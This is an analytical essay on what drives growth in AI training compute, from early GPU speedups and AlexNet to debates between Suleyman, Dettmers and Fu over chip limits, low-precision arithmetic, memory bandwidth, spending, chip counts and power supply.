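The handwriting experiment is open to this objection. Cireşan and colleagues report that the GPU sped up the core of the training 40-fold, but they don't describe how well they had tuned the program they compared it with. Their processor had four cores and instructions that work on four numbers at once. If the comparison program used neither, perfect use of both would have made it 16 times faster and cut the GPU's lead to 2.5-fold, the average that Lee and colleagues found. Cireşan and colleagues thought dividing the work among cores would be hard, so a real program would probably have gained less.

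The objection has less force against Raina and colleagues, who tried two highly optimized packages for matrix arithmetic on the processor and reported the faster one. Still, their headline 72.6-fold speedup is large partly because the processor slowed so much on the larger network. When the network grew about 11-fold, from 4.2 million weights to 45 million, the GPU took 9 times as long but the processor took 42 times as long. If the processor's time had grown in line with the number of weights, the GPU's lead would have been about 19-fold, and a processor with four cores might have halved that.

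That would still leave a nine- or tenfold lead, several times the 2.5-fold average. An average over many kinds of program can include a much larger gain on one kind, and GPUs are unusually well suited to large matrix products.

How much faster GPUs were determines what researchers could have done without them. If an ordinary processor were 40 times slower, the 114.5-hour training run on handwritten digits would have taken about six months. At 2.5 times slower, it would have taken 12 days. Researchers usually train many networks before they find a design that works, so six months per attempt would have ruled the project out, while 12 days would have seriously slowed it.

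### Larger networks from 2011 to 2013

Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford showed that large-scale training didn't need GPUs. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), they trained a network with a billion weights for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 ordinary processor cores. They trained five copies of the network on different parts of the data, with each copy spread over 169 machines. The copies sent their updates to central servers without waiting for one another, so a slow machine held up only its own copy.

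Le and colleagues trained the network on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then looked for single artificial neurons that responded to faces. The best one told faces from other images with 81.7 percent accuracy, compared with 64.8 percent for always answering "no face". When they removed images with detectable faces from the training set and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 72.5 percent, so the network had learned about faces from seeing them. They then trained it further on labeled pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It put 15.8 percent of ImageNet pictures into the right one of 22,000 categories, a relative improvement of 70 percent on the previous best.

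Le and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had found only simple features, such as edges, partly because they had shrunk their networks and datasets to finish training in a reasonable time. Their results are consistent with this, but they also changed the network design and the data, so scale may not fully explain the improvement.

The result that persuaded most of the field came from the University of Toronto in 2012 and took far less equipment. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the original paper with a new prologue, describes a convolutional network with 60 million weights, now known as AlexNet. The team trained it for five to six days on two GTX 580s, gaming cards that sold for about $500 each. The network didn't fit in the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so they put half of it on each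 card and let the two exchange data only at certain layers.

They entered a variant of AlexNet in that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. Their error was 15.3 percent, and the runner-up's was 26.2 percent.

Dean reports that the AlexNet team was the only one to use a neural network in the 2012 ImageNet contest, and that the vast majority of entries the next year used deep networks. The winning error rate fell to 11.7 percent in 2013 and 2.3 percent in 2017. A person who had practised for about 20 hours got just over 5 percent of the images wrong.

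Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, rebuilt the Google experiment with GPUs. Three machines with four gaming GPUs each trained a network with 1.8 billion weights in a couple of days. Its best face-detecting neuron reached 88.2 percent accuracy on a similar test. Twelve GPUs, which many more research groups could afford, had done work that took 16,000 processor cores at Google.

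Even reaching that speed took more than GPUs. Machines would have needed at least eight seconds to exchange 250 million weights over ordinary network cables, while a GPU could process an image in milliseconds, so Coates and colleagues bought much faster networking equipment. Their first program for the central calculation also reached only 300 billion FLOP/s on GPUs capable of more than a trillion. They got most of the missing speed by changing the neural network itself, grouping its neurons into blocks so that the calculation became a set of ordinary matrix products.

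They then used 16 machines to train a network six times larger, with 11.2 billion weights, and it did worse. Face detection fell to 86.5 percent, human body detection from 80.2 to 74.5 percent, and cat detection from 73.0 to 69.4 percent. Coates and colleagues thought networks of this size might need new algorithms.

### Hardware, data and training methods

These experiments are a fairly good test of whether hardware caused the advance, because Nvidia and its rivals developed GPUs for video games rather than for AI. The basic method was also old. Dean traces many of the key ideas in neural networks to the 1960s through the 1990s, and says that computers at the end of that period could handle only very small problems. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall in their prologue that backpropagation caused great excitement in the 1980s and then disappointed its supporters, because networks with many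 layers proved very hard to train. They say that, with hindsight, those networks needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

By a rough calculation, two processors from 1985 would have needed more than 1,700 years to train AlexNet. The training took two GPUs five or six days, and if Lee and colleagues' average applies, two well-tuned processors from 2010 would have needed two weeks. By Dean's figures, the performance of general-purpose processors doubled every 1.5 years from 1985 to 2003 and every two years from then until 2010, a total increase of about 46,000-fold. A huge increase in computing power was therefore necessary, but GPUs provided only the last part of it. Google's experiment shows that a large enough group could also reach the necessary computing power with ordinary processors.

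Labeled data on the scale of ImageNet were also new. ImageNet's makers paid people online to label its more than 15 million images, and its annual contest began in 2010. Earlier sets had tens of thousands of labeled images, and Krizhevsky and colleagues doubted that a network as large as theirs could have learned from so few without memorizing them.

Data alone did not produce the advance either. Every team in the contest had the same set of about 1.2 million training images, and the winning teams in 2010 and 2011, which used hand-designed methods, still had error rates above 25 percent. Those teams could also have bought the same graphics cards.

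Better training methods made up the rest. AlexNet's neurons use the formula max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a test, a small network using this formula reached a given training error six times faster than one using the traditional formula. The 32-bit speed of the best GPUs grew 57.8 percent a year, so hardware would have taken about four years to provide the same gain. Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with such large networks without the simpler formula.

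They also used dropout, then a recent technique, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't rely too much on any of them. They trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images as well, which made the training set 2,048 times larger, though many of the copies were nearly alike. Without the copies, they would have had to use a much smaller network, however fast their GPUs were.

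AlexNet had some built-in knowledge of the kind that Sutton says holds research back in the long run. Krizhevsky and colleagues argued that 1.2 million images were too few to define the task completely, so the network needed some assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels are related. Convolution supplies these assumptions. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks use convolution, but notes that they keep little else from the earlier methods.

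So the advance required computing power, but computing power alone was not enough. Coates and colleagues' work with 11.2 billion weights shows this most directly, because they had more hardware than AlexNet needed and could not get better results from it. Krizhevsky and colleagues seem to have judged this well at the time, since they expected to improve their results simply by waiting for both "faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

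### Suleyman's forecast for 2028

Suleyman argues that hardware is still driving AI because chips, memory and networks are all improving together. Peak speed per chip rose sevenfold and memory bandwidth fourfold from Nvidia's A100 in 2020 to its B200 generation in 2024. Training clusters have grown from AlexNet's two GPUs to hundreds of thousands.

Suleyman's best evidence on achieved speed is a standard test of how long a system takes to train BERT, an early language model. Eight V100 GPUs took 167 minutes in 2020, and eight H100s took 5.5 minutes in 2023, a 30-fold improvement. Peak 16-bit speed rose only about eightfold between those two chips, so the remaining factor of nearly four must have come from other improvements, such as better software, faster memory and shorter number formats. Using 256 H100s instead of eight, or 32 times as many, cut training to just under 20 seconds, which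 was only 16.5 times faster. Suleyman acknowledges that communication between chips takes up most of the time at that scale.

Suleyman's trillion-fold growth in training compute depends on a low starting point. Cireşan and colleagues made more than 10^15 weight updates to train their best network in 2010. At about six operations per update, that is at least 6 × 10^15 FLOP, or 60 times his figure for early deep learning. Measured from that network, training compute still grew about 17-billion-fold by 2025, or 4.8-fold a year instead of the 6.3-fold his figures imply.

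A bigger gap in the essay concerns data. Suleyman mentions a lack of data among the sceptics' objections, but he answers that the combined growth in hardware and software outweighs such limits. AlexNet needed a new dataset as much as it needed GPUs, so more computing power alone may not be enough for the next advance either.

Suleyman forecasts another 1,000-fold increase in "effective compute" by the end of 2028. Earlier in the essay, he defines effective compute as the number of calculations a computer can actually run during training. By that definition, it would have to grow about 12.5-fold a year, twice the past rate in his own figures.

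Suleyman may also be counting better algorithms, which reach the same performance with fewer operations. He cites research finding that the number of operations needed halves about every eight months. If that continues, algorithms will contribute a gain of about 17-fold by the end of 2028, leaving about 60-fold to come from hardware. If the best GPUs keep gaining speed at 68.7 percent a year, their rate since 2007, faster chips would provide only about fourfold of that. The remaining factor of about 14 would have to come from using more chips, running them for longer and getting closer to their peak speed.

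## The case that chip improvements are nearly used up

Suleyman's forecast assumes that chips will keep getting faster. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues that they have almost stopped improving. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he writes that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do everything a person can.) He attributes the later gains to features that chip makers could add only once: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that moves data in the background, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. He thinks no improvements of similar size are left.

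Dettmers argues that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources, and he bases his AI forecast on this rule. While GPUs improved exponentially, AI companies could get steady progress for roughly steady spending. Without better GPUs, spending has to grow exponentially, which he thought could continue for one or two more years. He expected improvements to whole racks of linked GPUs to run out in 2026 or 2027.

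Dettmers is an expert on short number formats, but his essay gives few figures. A month later, he said that an AI model had written more than 95 percent of the text from his dictated remarks and that he had then edited it.

### Shorter numbers

A chip multiplies two numbers much as people do on paper, by multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other. Two 8-digit numbers need 64 of these small products and two 4-digit numbers need 16, so halving the length cuts the circuit to about a quarter of its size. About four times as many multipliers then fit in the same space, but a path that delivers one 16-bit number per step can deliver only two 8-bit numbers, so multipliers beyond twice the original number would often be idle. Halving the bits therefore roughly doubles the speed.

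Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that moving from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic increases speed two- to threefold and halves memory use. The threefold figure probably refers to the B300, which is over 50 percent faster at 4-bit arithmetic than the B200, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

AI developers have adopted short numbers for training more slowly than chip makers have added support for them. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 8-bit numbers in most of the heavy arithmetic. They say no maker of an open large model had done this before. In trials on smaller models, 8-bit training reduced accuracy by less than 0.25 percent compared with 16-bit training. It also added work, because DeepSeek's programs had to keep passing partial results from the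 Tensor Cores to the ordinary cores for rescaling.

Four bits have only 16 combinations. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, a number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that multiplies them all. Before that factor is applied, a 5 has to be rounded to 4 or 6.

Training makes many tiny adjustments to a model, and rounding can erase them. If a program rounds 0.1 to the nearest whole number, it gets 0, and ten such adjustments add up to 0 instead of 1. One remedy is to round randomly, so that 0.1 becomes 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which keeps the average at 0.1.

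In its paper, Nvidia claims the first successful 4-bit training of models with billions of weights on several trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with accuracy comparable to 8-bit training. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, including Nvidia researchers, tested how much this result depends on keeping some layers in formats with more bits. They trained models with 8 billion and 30 billion weights on a trillion tokens each, keeping the last 15 percent of the layers in 16-bit. With their best method, the final prediction error was less than 1.2 percent above that of 16-bit training for the smaller model and less than 0.81 percent above it for the larger one.

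Training the 8-billion-weight model with every layer in 4-bit precision broke down after 300 billion tokens, a failure that short tests would have missed. The ranking of methods also did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first.

Keeping some layers in 16-bit takes away much of the gain from 4-bit training. If those layers do 15 percent of the arithmetic, and the 4-bit layers run four times as fast as 16-bit ones, then by Amdahl's law training is 1 / (0.15 + 0.85/4), or 2.8, times as fast as in 16-bit alone. Training entirely in 8-bit would already be twice as fast as in 16-bit, so moving to 4-bit adds only about 38 percent. If 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as 8-bit, the move adds about 70 percent.

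Going from 32 bits per number to 4 takes three halvings and makes chips about eight times as fast. Two more halvings would leave a single bit, and even a 2-bit number has only four possible values. Dettmers argues from his own research that chip makers have already adopted the best formats, and that any further change would trade memory use against speed. The difficulty of 4-bit training suggests he is right, at least for training. Running a finished model with 4-bit numbers is easier, and DeepSeek's V4 comes with a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit weights, according to SemiAnalysis.

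### Matrix units

Before an ordinary GPU core can multiply two numbers and add a third, the chip has to decode an instruction and fetch the three numbers. This overhead can take far more energy than the arithmetic. A first-generation Tensor Core fetches 48 numbers for its 64 multiply-and-adds, while ordinary cores would fetch 192.

If the overhead uses 20 times as much energy as one multiply-and-add, an ordinary core uses 21 units of energy per operation. Spreading the overhead over 64 operations cuts this to about 1.3 units. A larger matrix unit could not reduce it below 1, so all later enlargements together would save less than a quarter of the remaining energy. Larger units also need larger matrices to fill them.

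The data-moving unit on Dettmers's list, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, is a similar case. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe it as a way to copy data between the GPU's main memory and the small, fast memory near the cores while other work continues. Once the cores no longer have to manage the copying, that saving can't be repeated.

But Tensor Cores kept getting faster after they arrived. In 16-bit arithmetic, the B200 of 2024 has about 18 times the peak speed of the V100 of 2017. Both chips have Tensor Cores and the comparison uses the same number format, so neither the addition of Tensor Cores nor a change of format can explain the difference. Much of it came from more transistors.

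### The memory bottleneck

Dettmers's broader argument is that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel from where the chip stores it to where it uses it. His example is the cache, a small store of recently used data on the chip. Processors have several, all using the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because the data has farther to go. He says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay in a plain wire, but designers place amplifiers along long wires to reduce it, so he somewhat overstates the problem.

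The B200 shows the size of the mismatch. Its memory can deliver about 8 × 10^12 bytes per second. Dividing its 16-bit peak of 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s by this gives 275, so a program must do 275 operations on every byte it fetches to keep the chip busy. In general:

highest possible speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

When a language model with 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each answers one user, the GPU reads all 140 billion bytes of weights for every token, which takes 17.5 milliseconds. It does one multiplication and one addition with each weight. At peak speed, these 140 billion operations take 0.06 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

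Serving several users at once helps, because the GPU can use each weight for all of them before fetching the next:

| Users served at once | Operations per byte of weights | Highest possible share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 32 | 32 | 12% |
| 128 | 128 | 47% |
| 275 or more | 275 or more | 100% |

Shorter numbers save time here because there are fewer bytes to read, but they don't change the mismatch between memory speed and processing speed. Halving the bits doubles both how many numbers the memory can deliver per second and how many the chip can process, so the chip still has to do about 550 operations with each number it fetches to be fully used.

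While generating an answer, the GPU also keeps separate intermediate results for each user's conversation and rereads them all for every new token. According to figures from Zhao and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights stores 516 kilobytes per token, or about 52 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses these results to 70 kilobytes per token, or 7 gigabytes for the same conversation. At its past growth rate, memory bandwidth would have taken almost eight years to increase sevenfold.

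### Transistors

Transistors are still shrinking, but Nvidia's recent chips have gained little from it. The number of transistors rose from 21 billion in the V100 in 2017 to 80 billion in the H100, a chip of about the same size, in 2022. It doubled about every 2.6 years. The B200, which followed two years later, has two pieces of silicon, called dies, with 104 billion transistors each. That is only 1.3 times as many per die as in the H100, because Nvidia stayed with a version of the same manufacturing process.

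Lower cost per transistor used to be half the benefit of shrinking:

cost per transistor = price of a silicon wafer / number of working transistors on it

For decades, each new process put about twice as many transistors on a wafer for little extra money. Newer processes take many more manufacturing steps, so wafers have become much more expensive and the saving per transistor has shrunk. Manufacturers don't publish their prices, and industry estimates differ on whether the cost per transistor is still falling slowly or stopped falling in the early 2010s.

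Physics also sets a minimum energy for computing. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least kT ln 2, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The B200 draws about 1,000 watts, so at peak speed each 16-bit operation uses about 4.5 × 10^-13 joules, which is 160 million times the minimum for one bit. Even if one operation erases several thousand bits, the chip still uses tens of thousands of times the minimum energy.

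Designers will reach other limits long before that one. The voltage limit that ended Dennard scaling still applies, and smaller transistors do little to speed up memory access.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and a vice president at Together AI, replied to Dettmers a week later. Together AI sells computing for AI, so it benefits if customers expect more computing to be worthwhile. Its *Research POV* (2025) summarizes Fu's argument that large training runs, such as DeepSeek-V3's, often achieve only about 20 percent of peak speed and that finished models often run at less than 10 percent. He also argued that existing models had been trained on older hardware, and that the results from clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs were not yet known.

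Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3's training ran at 39 percent of the chip's peak speed, or 385 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. They use the 16-bit peak, although much of the training used 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, so the share measured against it is about 19 percent, which may be where Fu's figure comes from. On a newer chip, the same program would reach an even smaller share of the 4-bit peak, even though it would run no slower.

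No large training run gets close to 100 percent, so the possible gain from Fu's 20 percent is probably well below fivefold. DeepSeek-V3's timings show that the waste comes from several smaller problems. Each training step took 19.9 seconds, and GPUs spent 2.1 of those seconds waiting for work from other GPUs. Removing all of that waiting would have made training about 12 percent faster. Part of each GPU was also busy with communication instead of arithmetic. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between GPUs to comply with US export rules, so its figure may be lower than other companies could reach.

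Better software would also be a one-time gain. Doubling the share of peak performance used from 20 to 40 percent would equal about 16 months of progress at the rate the best GPUs have improved since 2007. The full fivefold gain, from 20 to 100 percent, would equal about three years.

Low utilization could count in Dettmers's favor. If GPUs are waiting for data from memory, as his argument predicts, better programs can help only so much. If poor software or badly matched equipment is holding them back, engineers can fix it. One large example is Elon Musk's Colossus data centers, which reached about 11 percent of peak speed, against about 40 percent at rival companies, according to a report by The Information that Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* relays. At those rates, Colossus needs about 3.6 GPUs to do the work of one at a rival.

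Musk's company had tried to combine Colossus 1 with two other sites more than ten miles away. Signals took too long to travel between them, and the sites had different generations of chips, so faster chips had to wait for slower ones. The company rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The case supports Fu's point about wasted capacity, but it shows that buying more of the newest GPUs does not guarantee a proportional gain.

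Dettmers and Fu debated their essays on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026). Fu argued that AI agents had become good enough to help write the low-level programs that run on GPUs, which might make some of the unused speed easier to recover. Dettmers doubts that hardware will keep improving, but he considers current AI useful and also urged people to use agents.

### The routes that remain

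Dettmers accepts that faster memory and better packaging will bring some further gains. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed next to the processor and linked to it by a very wide connection. Nvidia has used it in data center GPUs since 2016, and newer versions helped produce the fourfold rise in bandwidth that Suleyman cites. Peak processing speed rose faster than bandwidth, so the gap between them grew. Zhao and colleagues suggest stacking memory directly on top of the processor, which would further shorten the distance data travels but limit how much memory fits.

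The machines that print chip patterns can't print a die above a certain area, and Nvidia's largest die had almost reached that limit. Putting several dies in one package gets around it. The B200 joins two dies with a much faster link than earlier multi-die Nvidia GPUs, such as the K80, had. The second die makes the package faster, but two dies need about twice as much silicon and power as one, so speed per dollar or per watt improves much less.

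Linking more GPUs into one system has brought a larger gain, at least on paper. Many recent language models split their work among specialized parts called experts, and for every token the GPUs have to send data to the experts and collect the results. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could produce text for one user if communication were the only limit. With ordinary network connections of 50 gigabytes per second, the two transfers take 121 microseconds. Their method counts this time twice for each of the model's 61 layers:

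2 × 121 microseconds × 61 = 14.8 milliseconds per token, or about 67 tokens per second

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system links 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second. That is 18 times the bandwidth of a 50-gigabyte-per-second link, and it raises the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues stress that nobody had tested this figure, and real systems also need time for the arithmetic.

Copper cables carry signals at these speeds for only a few metres, so systems much larger than a rack need optical links. Google already connects racks of its TPUs through optical switches. Building the optics into the same package as the chip would save energy, but this is at an earlier stage. Nvidia's first products to do so are network switches rather than GPUs.

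### Dettmers's dates

Performance per dollar has risen since its supposed peak around 2018. Growth slowed for a time on ordinary cores, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips then roughly doubled performance per dollar on Epoch AI's measure, which doesn't count gains from shorter number formats. The think tank IFP estimates a smaller gain for training. It puts the best chips of the previous generation at about 70 percent of Blackwell's price-performance, which makes Blackwell about 1.4 times as good.

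Dettmers also gets the chronology wrong. He lists 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores and high-bandwidth memory among the features that came after the peak, but Nvidia's data center GPUs had all three by 2017. His case is stronger as a claim about the future, because the gains from using shorter numbers are nearly used up.

His prediction for racks is harder to judge so far. Nvidia's roadmap gave the name NVL144 to its first Vera Rubin rack, the successor to the GB200 system, but SemiAnalysis points out that the rack still has 72 GPU packages. On that plan, the new generation does not repeat the jump in the number of linked GPUs, although each GPU may still be faster.

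Dettmers gave scaling one or two more years, a period that ends between December 2026 and December 2027, so that deadline has not passed either. SpaceXAI planned to add another 660,000 GPUs in 2026, for a total of nearly 1.44 million, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). The company is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring them fully online. An expansion this large shows that scaling had not yet hit a physical limit, but it also fits Dettmers's prediction that further progress would become much more expensive.

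## The case that the growth comes mainly from buying more chips

AI companies' budgets have already been growing exponentially for years, as Dettmers warns they will have to once chips stop improving. Training compute for AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to increased spending and a smaller part to better hardware. If so, the future of AI depends less on the speed of chips than on how many of them companies can pay for, obtain and power.

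### Splitting the growth in training compute

Training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips 1.49-fold. Training compute is the money spent multiplied by the computing that each dollar buys, so the second and third figures should multiply to give the first:

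3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

Factors that multiply add up on a logarithmic scale, so the share of the growth that comes from better chips is

ln 1.49 / ln 5.2 = 0.40 / 1.65 ≈ 24 percent

Higher spending accounts for the other 76 percent. Better chips alone would take four years to deliver the fivefold increase that companies now get in one. The same figures give a rough idea of what would happen if either source of growth dried up:

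| What keeps growing | Growth in training compute per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and performance per dollar | 5.2-fold | 4.2 years |
| Spending only | 3.5-fold | 5.5 years |
| Performance per dollar only | 1.49-fold | 17 years |

So even if Dettmers is right about chips, training compute could keep growing quickly as long as budgets did. The table treats the two factors as independent, but they probably aren't. Companies might not have raised their spending 3.5-fold a year if chips had not improved.

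The figures match so closely partly by luck, because the fivefold growth goes back to 2020 while the price-performance figure covers only 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's wide range for price-performance would put the share of growth from better chips anywhere between about 19 and 31 percent.

In older data, better hardware accounts for a larger share of the growth. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023. Training compute for such models grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, according to Epoch AI. Together, these rates imply that the amount of computing each dollar bought grew about 1.75-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 39 percent of the growth in compute, and higher spending accounts for the other 61 percent. The 39 percent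 includes everything that made a dollar go further, such as Tensor Cores, shorter numbers and better use of the hardware.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

A company can also raise training compute by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to speed per chip, number of chips and training time for the ten largest models at any given time since 2018. Speed per chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips provided about 27 percent of the growth in training compute, more chips 40 percent and longer runs 33 percent.

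The three factors multiply to 3.6, slightly below the 4.17-fold growth in training compute that Epoch AI measured directly, because many developers publish only some of the figures. The result depends somewhat on which models and years are included. Among the five largest models at any time, more chips accounted for 48 percent of the growth. If the data start in 2017, speed per chip grows 1.6-fold a year instead of 1.41-fold, perhaps because Tensor Cores arrived that year.

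In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, each on a single campus, and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Speed grew 2.5-fold a year, while the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. By this count, better chips account for half of the growth, twice their share in Epoch AI's spending figures.

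The difference comes mostly from chip prices. Hardware costs for these systems grew 1.9-fold a year, faster than the number of chips, because newer chips cost more. Speed per dollar therefore grew only about 1.3-fold a year, which accounts for 30 percent of the growth in total speed on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from spending more money, both on additional chips and on more expensive ones.

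Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and their cost estimates can be off by a factor of three. Still, the largest systems have grown so much that the upward trend in chip counts and cost is hard to doubt. Summit, the leading machine of 2019, had 28,000 GPUs and cost about $200 million. Colossus had 200,000 in March 2025 and cost about $7 billion.

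### How many chips train one model

More chips help only if they can work on the same model. Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion weights on 16,384 H100 chips. At 2 bytes each, the weights alone take up 800 gigabytes, ten times the memory of an H100, so each copy of the model has to be spread over many chips.

Engineers start by splitting the columns of every weight matrix evenly among eight chips. Each chip multiplies the same inputs by its own columns, and then the chips combine their results. They have to do this several times in every layer. If a layer has 16,384 outputs and the chips are working on 2,048 tokens, the results come to 67 megabytes. Sending them takes 0.07 milliseconds over the 900-gigabyte-per-second links in Nvidia's GB200 racks and 1.3 milliseconds over a 50-gigabyte-per-second network connection. A large model needs hundreds of these exchanges for each set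 of tokens, so companies usually keep chips that share a matrix in the same server or rack.

They also split the layers. Sixteen groups of eight chips each hold a sixteenth of the layers and pass their results to the next group, like workers on an assembly line. This takes much less communication, but the later groups have nothing to do until the first results reach them. To shorten the wait, the program cuts the examples into pieces and sends them through one after another. In the simplest schedule, with p groups and m pieces,

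share of time spent idle = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 16 groups and 16 pieces, the chips are idle 48 percent of the time. With 64 pieces, it is 19 percent.

These 128 chips hold one complete copy of the model. The company splits the data among 128 such copies, which together use all 16,384 chips. Each copy computes how its examples should change the weights. Then all the copies combine their results, so they start the next step with identical weights. In a standard method, each chip sends about twice its share of the 800 gigabytes, or 12.5 gigabytes, over the network in 0.25 seconds.

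That quarter of a second stays about the same however many copies there are, but each chip's share of the arithmetic shrinks. If a batch has 16.8 million tokens, each step takes 6 × 400 billion × 16.8 million, or about 4 × 10^19, operations:

| Chips | Time for the arithmetic in each step | Time to combine the results |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 6.1 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| 65,536 | 1.5 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
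| 262,144 | 0.38 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| 1,048,576 | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 seconds |

The chips can send much of the data while they are still calculating, so the exchange may add little time with up to about 250,000 chips. With a million, they would spend most of each step waiting. Larger batches would give them more arithmetic to do between exchanges, but beyond a certain size, extra examples add little to what the model learns from each step.

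Communication takes time and also costs money. On average, the network between servers made up 17 percent of the hardware and energy cost of the training runs that Cottier and colleagues studied, compared with 44 percent for the AI chips.

### Slower growth in new capacity

If a $1 billion cost grows 3.5-fold a year, it reaches $150 billion in four years, so this growth has to slow at some point. Growth in the supply of chips has already slowed. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown since then, but it is not statistically significant. It may be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

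Training compute can outgrow the supply of chips only if the leading developers take a larger share of the chips, switch some from serving users to training, or train for longer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so they could take more. But if their computing power grew fivefold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year and reach 100 percent in about two years. Epoch AI expects the top developers to have a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production.

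Training for longer has a limit too. Epoch AI finds that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, partly because a company that started later could use better chips and methods and finish with a better model. On current trends, the largest runs will reach nine months around 2027, with an uncertainty range of 2025 to 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

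### Electricity and construction time

Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to be the main constraint. The power needs of the largest AI supercomputers had doubled every year, and if that continued, the leading one would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They knew of no industrial site that used that much power, and as of early 2025 no publicly reported data center campus had passed 1 gigawatt.

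In the first year or so, companies built faster than this trend. The table compares the extrapolation for June 2026 with Epoch AI's figures for computing capacity, power and cost.

| Largest AI site | Trend for June 2026 | Reported in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 760,000 (Meta Prometheus) |
| Power | 600 megawatts | about 1,100 megawatts (Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle) |
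| Cost | $14 billion for hardware | $35 billion in all (New Carlisle) |

The costs are not quite comparable because the $14 billion leaves out the building. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the building costs about $10 billion per gigawatt, which would raise their figure to roughly $20 billion. By November, Colossus 2 had reached 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the one million that the trend projected for June 2027.

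Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether scaling could continue to 2030 was more cautious than the study by Pilz and colleagues, which cites Epoch's extrapolation of 6 gigawatts for that year. Power would have to grow about 53 percent a year to go from New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts to 6 by mid-2030, about half the rate of the annual doubling so far. Power has therefore limited scaling less so far than either study might have led readers to expect.

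The price of electricity is also less of an obstacle than the supply. Energy made up only 2 to 6 percent of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely, so doubling its price would raise the total by only 2 to 6 percent. But AI chips worldwide now draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. SpaceXAI's decision to build its own 1.2-gigawatt power plant suggests that the grid could not supply the company quickly enough.

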